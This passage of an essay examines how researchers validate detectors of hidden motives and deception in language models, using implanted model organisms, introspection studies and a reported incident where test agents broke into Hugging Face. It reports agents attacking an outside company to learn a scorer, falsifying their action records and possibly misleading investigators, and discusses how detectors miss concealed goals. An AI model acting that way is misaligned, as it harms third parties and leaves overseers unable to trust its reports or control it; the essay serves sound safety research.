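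The best reply is that a model's beliefs about plain facts are easier to check than its motives. Researchers can ask it the same question in many neutral settings and see whether the answers agree. This gives them a fairly good criterion for testing lie detectors, but it helps little with testing motive detectors, because a model can flatter people, encourage them to become attached to it or favour Russia without saying anything it believes to be false.

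Researchers can also take labels from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If the reasoning sets out a plan to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but object that this method labels deceptive answers as honest when the model doesn't write down its plan. Suppose a model deceives people in 100 of 200 answers and writes down its plan in 60 of them. A detector that recognises only written plans will find all 60 labelled cases and appear perfect, although it misses the other 40. A truly perfect detector will flag all 100, but the researchers will count 40 of these as false alarms, so its specificity will appear to be 71%.

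One reply is that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, so unwritten deception may be rare. The most sophisticated known examples of deception involve written reasoning. But Smith and colleagues note that researchers might be unable to recognise deception without written reasoning, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that it is rare. Future models may also need to write less, or may learn to disguise what they write.

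The approach that fits implanted goals best is to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour follows the supposed goal. Smith and colleagues adopt a practical view of mental states from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief or goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that has one. A motive then differs from a habit in what it predicts when circumstances change. For the model that favours Russia, a test might look like this:

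| Situation | If the model wants to help Russia | If it has learned to praise Russia |
|---|---|---|
| The user never mentions Russia, but one policy would clearly benefit it | Favours that policy | Shows no preference |
| The user mentions Russia in a question that cannot affect its interests | Has no reason to praise it | Praises it |
| The user says that praise for Russia will make them vote against it | Avoids praise | Praises it anyway |

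Smith and colleagues regard such tests as valuable but difficult. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. But they may know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model. Changing the prompt to test a belief may also change the belief or start new role-play. A model that only converses also takes no actions that could contradict its words, so Smith and colleagues are more optimistic about testing models that carry out tasks with software.

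Implanting a behaviour makes it easier to test for a motive, because the makers have a particular goal in mind. They can work out how a model with that goal would behave and test this in thousands of variations on identical copies of the model. A failure would still be ambiguous, because a model might want to help Russia without realising which policy would do so. But if the behaviour fitted the goal across many varied situations, that would be good evidence of a motive in Dennett's sense. Sheshadri and colleagues could not provide this evidence, because they measured the strength of each behaviour only in scenarios where it was supposed to appear.

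### Concealed or unrecognised

Even an implant that is clearly a motive may be the wrong kind for testing a particular detector. A detector that relies on signs of concealment would find someone who hides a prejudice but miss someone who is unaware of having one.

Many of the models readily admitted their behaviours when asked, before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess. The researchers take this as a sign that the models were aware of the behaviours. If so, the finished models may represent concealed motives but cannot represent unrecognised ones.

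However, the evidence differs by training method. All the models trained on documents often confessed, but most of those trained on demonstrations did not confess reliably, even before any training against confessing. The documents described PRISM-4's behaviour, so the models trained on them may have just been repeating the description when they confessed. A person could similarly repeat a psychologist's report about himself without recognising himself in it. The models trained on demonstrations had no such text to repeat, and may have been unaware of their behaviour or unable to put it into words.

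Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the target model not to confess, using conversations in which a different model, playing PRISM-4, came under pressure to do so. An AI model rewrote the answers to remove any admissions, and the target model learned from the results. Its denials may therefore be a conditioned response too. People usually conceal a prejudice because they expect trouble if it comes out, but nothing in this procedure shows that the model expects anything. After this training, a model that knows about its behaviour and one that does not may give the same denial.

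### What models can report about their own training

Some models can describe tendencies they were never taught to describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked how they chose between lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different considerations. The model could report the weights accurately without seeing its own choices. Since the weights were random, it could not have worked them out from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

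*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small change to a model can be enough to make it able to describe its own behaviour. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which this ability weakened when the behaviour depended on a trigger. Models with triggered behaviours, like the sleeper agents, may therefore be among the least able to describe what they do.

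Models seem much worse at predicting their general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked mostly ordinary models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Across nine sets of tests, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was only .04. It rose to .24 when the models were shown the exact test questions, but the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well (.28). Their apparent self-knowledge was mostly knowledge of how AI assistants tend to behave.

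The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points on average. To check whether this was concealment, Blandfort and Pawar used a list experiment, like the one in the Mississippi survey. It recovered no useful information where direct questions had failed, which suggests that the models did not know the answer. But Blandfort and Pawar caution that their tests could not fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

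A model may also contain information about its behaviour that it does not normally express. Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of all sizes described their implanted behaviours less than 10% of the time without an introspection adapter. With an adapter, the largest model they tested described them 77% of the time. On AuditBench, an adapter produced at least some correct descriptions from 50 of the 56 models. They argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has, because adding even a single fixed pattern to the activations more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions in one model. But the adapter may instead give the model access to information that it already contained but could not use.

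Researchers may be able to build separate test cases for reportable and unreportable preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares one model at two stages of training. By the later stage, the model's performance on the task had improved only modestly, but its reports of the trained preferences had become much more accurate, without any training in self-report. The earlier version could stand in for someone with an unrecognised preference, a test case that AuditBench was not designed to provide. However, the preferences belonged to invented characters, so the doubt about role-play applies here too.

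A model that can report its behaviours may not be able to report the motive behind them. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to a rebuilt version of the model from the first auditing game, which its makers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never reported that it was trying to get high scores. It may have had that goal without being able to state it, or it may have had many separate habits and no goal connecting them.

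One of the 16 was a behaviour that the training had not directly instilled, which suggests that the model had learned something broader than a list of habits. But its training also included documents about the flaws, and it could have learned the behaviour from them. The evidence would be stronger if the model exploited a new flaw that was described to it only after training.

### Whether psychologists know what they are measuring

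Psychologists could not tell from the IAT whether students liked the fictional Niffites or were only playing along, and the same question arises about Llama and PRISM-4. The dispute over whether the IAT measures a separate implicit attitude is also partly about whether such an attitude exists.

This doubt is greater for AI models than for people. Psychologists may disagree about whether a manager is hostile to Black applicants or just habitually hires people like herself, but they agree that she is capable of hostility, and they know a lot about what people generally want. Researchers disagree about which drives language models have, if any, and the models' apparent beliefs change much more with context than people's do.

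There may be no fact about exactly which motive explains a person's or a model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes he left his keycard at home but may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, "wants to help Russia" and "wants readers to think well of Russia" may predict the same behaviour from a model in every situation anyone cares about. If so, no training record could show which description is correct, and a detector that reported either one should count as right.

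## Whether results on implanted goals carry over to goals that arose in ordinary training

Even if a model organism has a real motive and researchers know exactly what it is, a detector that finds that motive may still fail on a model whose motive arose in ordinary training. Premise 5 holds only if the detector responds to something that implanted and natural motives share, but the detector may instead respond to something that only deliberate training leaves behind.

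### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually implant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a model on thousands of examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that this training detectably changes the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text.

The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through both the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each of the first few words, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts. They then used one tool to translate this average difference into the words it most resembled, and another to add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions.

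One of their 33 model organisms had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The translation of its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, its text included a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues gave such results to an AI agent, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

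The 91% figure overstates how well the agent found hidden goals, because the scoring was lenient. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts, and for those the agent needed only to name the topic, such as cake baking. It got most of the details right for only 30% of all the organisms. An agent can name the topic of the training data without identifying the model's goal. If a model's activations strongly represent Russia, the model may have a goal of helping Russia, or its training data may have contained thousands of warnings about Russia. The matched pairs used by Kane and colleagues guard against mistaking one for the other, but AuditBench has no such pairs.

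Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can predict the examples slightly better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took three models and replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

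Ordinary training covers a huge range of subjects, so it should leave a much weaker trace. Minder and colleagues found little or none after the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. A detector that depends on the trace could do very well on a benchmark and badly on natural motives. Suppose 90% of the organisms in a benchmark have a readable trace, and a detector finds 95% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its sensitivity would be 87.5% on the benchmark (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) but 20% on natural motives that leave no trace.

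Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to a training set of 40,000 documents about false facts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 unrelated texts, the agent could on average identify no more than the general topic. But one of the three models tested also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker trace.

### Equal behaviour, unequal detection

Measuring how much the training method matters therefore requires comparing models that show their behaviours equally often. AuditBench found large differences between training methods, but its models varied in how often they showed their behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues designed their study to remove this variation in frequency.

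They trained 61 organisms from two small open models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. Some learned from demonstrations, some from documents, and others from pairs of answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. They used each method both with and without unrelated data mixed in.

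The seventh recipe, which Szablewski and colleagues call integrated training, was the most realistic. One of the small models, OLMo, has public training data, so they could add a quirk to the data for its original preference training and repeat that whole stage. The model then acquired the quirk along with everything else it learned in that stage.

They adjusted the amount and speed of training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all came within six percentage points of the integrated version. They then tried four detection techniques. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another was steering, which adds activation differences while the model writes, as Minder and colleagues had done. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into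 words the model is inclined to produce. The Jacobian lens also corrects for changes from one layer to the next.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a clean "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. The teachers were the organisms or models that had simply received an instruction to show a quirk. The table gives the average success of the activation oracle:

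| How the model acquired its quirk | Oracle's success |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher given DPO after its ordinary training | 6.0% |
| From a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

The oracle looks promising when tested on typical organisms but nearly useless when tested on the students of DPO teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the documents and demonstrations are written in an unnatural style that leaves its own signature. A student learns from answers in its teacher's normal style, so it may not pick up the signature.

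The easiest recipe to detect varied with the quirk, the original model and the detection technique, although integrated training was nearly always among the hardest for the oracle and for steering. When Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt the submarine organisms with AI-generated data, they became harder to detect, even though they mentioned submarines as often as before. Changing only the order of the training examples made little difference, which suggests that the other results are not just chance. But the team tested this only with the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in any case.

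The results of Szablewski and colleagues also cast doubt on mixing as a remedy. In eight comparisons, adding an equal amount of unrelated data clearly lowered the oracle's success twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. These results may differ from Minder and colleagues' because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant, but the two studies also used different quirks and tools.

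Detectors generally did better when they could compare an organism with the original model. There may be no suitable original for a model with a natural motive. If the model acquired the motive in the same training that taught it to hold a conversation, comparing it with an earlier version will show both changes at once. Minder and colleagues found that a narrow implant stood out clearly even in such a comparison, but a natural motive might not.

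These were tiny models with harmless quirks, and the most realistic recipe changed only one stage of training. Nobody can use the 10.8% to predict how often an oracle would find a real motive in a leading commercial model. A long period of training that rewards the same goal in many different tasks might even make the goal easier to read. The study does show that a score from one recipe is little help in predicting the score from another, and the same should hold for predicting results on ordinary training.

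### Organisms that lose other abilities

A model organism can be unrealistically easy to detect because of a trace left by its training, or unrealistically hard to detect because its other abilities were damaged. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare each organism with the model it came from on general knowledge, conversation quality, whether an AI judge can tell their written reasoning apart, and whether activation differences reveal what the training was about.

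When they applied these checks to 19 of the organisms from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens worked better on organisms that had stayed closer to the original model. Its success correlated .76 with general knowledge, .61 with quality of conversation and .58 with how natural the reasoning looked. With only 19 organisms, these correlations are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the .76 is roughly .45 to .90). The organisms also share just three quirks, so a single quirk that was easy to detect and easy to train without damage could explain much of the relationship.

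Wang and colleagues found better evidence in another public set, in which each organism follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Its makers had trained the organisms to answer only "yes" or "no", and their scores in ordinary conversation fell to 86% of the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO, using the same rules and original model. The logit lens improved most on the organisms whose knowledge and conversation recovered most. Differences between the rules cannot easily explain this, because each organism is compared with a version trained on the same rule. But the new recipe may have changed other things that help the lens, so the result does not prove that damage from the original training had made the lens less effective.

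The relation was less consistent in 163 organisms that Wang and colleagues built themselves, with biases in medical reasoning. Among organisms that recommended lower doses for Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the bias in those that were more accurate on medical questions (a correlation of .49). Among organisms that were too ready to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, the lens revealed less in those that were better at conversation (−.40). Damage can apparently distort a detector's results in either direction.

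To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend averaging an organism's settings with those of the original model. In one organism, undoing a fifth of the change from training did not make the bias less frequent. They advise against mixing in chat data because it made the organisms' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, so an organism built on one group's advice may fail the other group's check.

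All four checks rely on the assumption that a realistic organism resembles its original model. This is reasonable for a commercial model, whose developers would probably notice if it started repeating itself. But a motive that developed over months of training might also change much else about a model, in which case an organism that differed from its original only in the motive would be unrealistic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks are only proxies for realism and that researchers could optimise for them too much.

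### The "fried" critique

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) reports damage in several widely used sets of model organisms, including AuditBench. Almost every organism had less consistent preferences than the model it was built from. Most still did well on a test of general knowledge, but none stayed close to its original model on all the tests. One AuditBench organism, built from a Qwen model that normally reasons before it answers, formatted its reasoning correctly 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original.

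The most serious finding for detectors is that model organisms reproduced their training text. The group collected 18,584 texts from AuditBench models trained on documents, without instructing them to play PRISM-4. Of these texts, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory that supposedly built it. When asked what inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattery model cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

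Arcadia Alignment checked 300 of these leaks and judged 41% of them irrelevant to the prompt. About half of the irrelevant ones also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact, which amounts to about 3% of all the texts (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5). If every text were equally likely to contain such a leak, an investigator who collected 100 texts would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one plain description of the behaviour, without needing a detector of motives.

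This may help explain why the tool that had the model continue plain text in large batches was the best in AuditBench, and why it did so well on models trained on documents. The explanation is uncertain because the group counted leaks in the Qwen models, while AuditBench's main results come from Llama. In a comment on the post, independent researchers reported similar leaks in many other public organisms. They also reported that a tool designed to find such text succeeded 73% of the time on AuditBench, well above the other tools.

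An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained its models without reasoning, using a new conversation format for Qwen, which probably explained the broken reasoning. The author added that the team had barely used the Qwen models. This is a good answer to the complaint about reasoning, but it does not address the leaks.

Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong. They accepted that the loss of consistent preferences might mean something, but pointed out that the drops in general knowledge were small and mostly affected models trained to be poetic, flattering or funny. A model trained to write poetically can't be expected to follow precise instructions as well as before. The commenter also thought that predicting web text, another of the group's tests, was a poor measure for models trained to hold conversations.

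Even this commenter agreed that the quirks were more conspicuous than they should be for testing auditing methods. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the organisms are bad models in general. An organism that readily describes its own quirk is a poor test of a motive detector, even if it is a good model in other respects.

### What failure on an easy organism shows

If implanted goals are easier to detect than goals that arose in ordinary training, a detector that misses the implanted ones should miss the others too, but finding the implanted ones is little evidence that it can find those that arose in ordinary training. Comparisons of extreme groups in psychology are likewise more useful for ruling out a measure than for validating it.

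The rule holds when a detector succeeds on an organism, but it is too strong when the detector fails, because the organism may not be easier in every respect the detector depends on. For example, if a model is trained to answer only "yes" or "no", its training may be clearly detectable in its activations, but a detector that reads written reasoning will have no text to analyze. The same detector might do well on an ordinary model that explains its decisions at length.

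A detector's failure is weaker evidence against it when the organism may have unnoticed damage. As a hypothetical example, suppose a detector is equally likely to be good or bad, and that on a healthy, easy organism a good one fails 5% of the time and a bad one 60%. One failure then raises the chance that the detector is bad from 50% to 92%. Now suppose that half of all organisms have unnoticed damage, and that good detectors fail on 50% of the damaged ones and bad detectors on 70%. Overall, good detectors then fail 27.5% of the time and bad ones 65%, so one failure raises the chance that the detector is bad to only 70%.

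Researchers can partly restore the rule by checking that the organism still has what the detector needs. Before attributing a missed quirk to the logit lens, for example, they could test whether it reads ordinary facts from the organism's activations as well as from the original model's. Failure across many recipes, including some that cause little damage, would also be much stronger evidence than failure on one.

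Arcadia Alignment suggests testing countermeasures on severe model organisms, because a countermeasure that works in a nearly worst case should work in milder ones. For detectors, a severe organism is close to the best case, because strong, frequent behaviour is usually easier to notice. A detector that works on a severe organism may therefore not work on milder ones.

### Fruit flies and disease models

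The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it can refer to a species that researchers study largely unaltered or to an animal altered to have a particular disease. Research on ordinary fruit flies tells biologists about heredity in many other species, while a mouse bred to develop tumours is meant to stand in for human patients with cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) makes a related distinction between exemplars, which represent a whole class of living things, and surrogates, which replace a specific target.

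An AI model trained to flatter people is much more like the mouse than the fly, because researchers chose it for its symptom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biomedical researchers also tend to choose surrogates for their symptoms rather than for the cause of the disease, which lets them study a disorder whose cause they do not know or cannot reproduce. But the same symptom may have a different cause in the animal, and a treatment aimed at that cause may then do nothing for patients.

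A detector that relies on traces of narrow training has the same weakness. The traces come from how the researchers implanted the flattery, so a model that learned to flatter because users rewarded it would not have them.

Biologists who extrapolate from animals to people rely on common ancestry and on evidence that the same mechanism is at work in both. The case for extrapolating from implanted goals is strong on ancestry, because a model with implanted flattery and one that learned to flatter in ordinary training may both derive from the same original model. The evidence for a shared mechanism is poor, because nobody has shown that flattery learned from demonstrations works the same way inside a model as flattery learned from users' approval.

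A surrogate needs to resemble its target only in the respect that matters to the study. Laboratories once used rabbits, and later frogs, as pregnancy tests. The tests relied only on the animals' reaction to human hormones, so the animals' own pregnancies did not have to resemble a woman's. Similarly, a detector that responds when a model represents its own statement as false could be tested on models made to lie in very artificial ways, provided that models whose lying arose in ordinary training also represent their lies as false. Researchers would have to establish that separately, but it is a much smaller task than making the test models natural in every way.

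Biologists bred laboratory animals to be as uniform as possible so that others could repeat their experiments, but highly uniform animals can be less representative of the populations they stand for. Some researchers now expose laboratory mice to microbes again for this reason. Integrated training is a similar attempt to restore some of the variety that narrow fine-tuning removes. AI developers could go further and study models that went through normal training with no implant, which would be the counterpart of the fruit fly.

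### A motive that nobody implanted

Models sometimes misbehave when no one has implanted a goal in them, as Qwen did when it claimed to have run code. Such cases are realistic, but investigators have no training record of the motive, so they have to infer it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that the agents' main goal seemed to be to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR's investigators could tell, nobody had built the main model involved to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

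The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Agents often stated their aims outright. They also tried to falsify the records of their actions but made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, which makes the reasoning more credible.

The agents' situation supports the same conclusion. About two days before the main attack, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers, so they had little reason to steal them. But they believed the scorer would also read their records and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes. It is hard to explain why they spent days researching the scorer instead, unless they believed in the check and wanted to get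 past it.

One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to hack, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. This also fits the motive, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have stopped running.

About 700 agents took part, and they may have had different motives. METR reports that agents joined partly because they were inclined to help one another. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to cooperate in certain cases. An agent that joined because another agent asked it to may have had no interest of its own in the scorer.

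The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. This is a form of criterion contamination, because the model's own tendencies may have influenced the account of why its copies acted as they did. Agents had also falsified actions in about 7% of the records, although all the examples METR found were small tests.

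The best check would have been to rerun the agents with one change, convincing them that the scorer looked only at the code. Agents that wanted to get past the scorer should then have submitted the code and left Hugging Face alone. Agents that mainly wanted to help their peers should have kept joining in with whatever the others were doing. METR could not try this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

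Investigators could also look for the origin of the motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine, among other questions, whether developers can trace the misbehaviour to specific training runs, which was outside the agreed scope at OpenAI. If developers repeated the training without the suspected runs and the behaviour disappeared, they would know what had caused it and would have something close to a training record for a motive that nobody had intended.

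Even with better evidence about each case, a collection of natural cases would be a biased test for detectors. The 700 agents came almost entirely from two models, so they count as one or two cases. Researchers know about this motive only because the agents discussed it at length and attacked another company. A model is unlikely to enter the collection if its motive doesn't appear in its written reasoning and it does nothing conspicuous, just as guilty suspects who pass a polygraph test rarely enter the field studies. A detector could therefore recognise every known natural motive and still miss most of the unknown ones.
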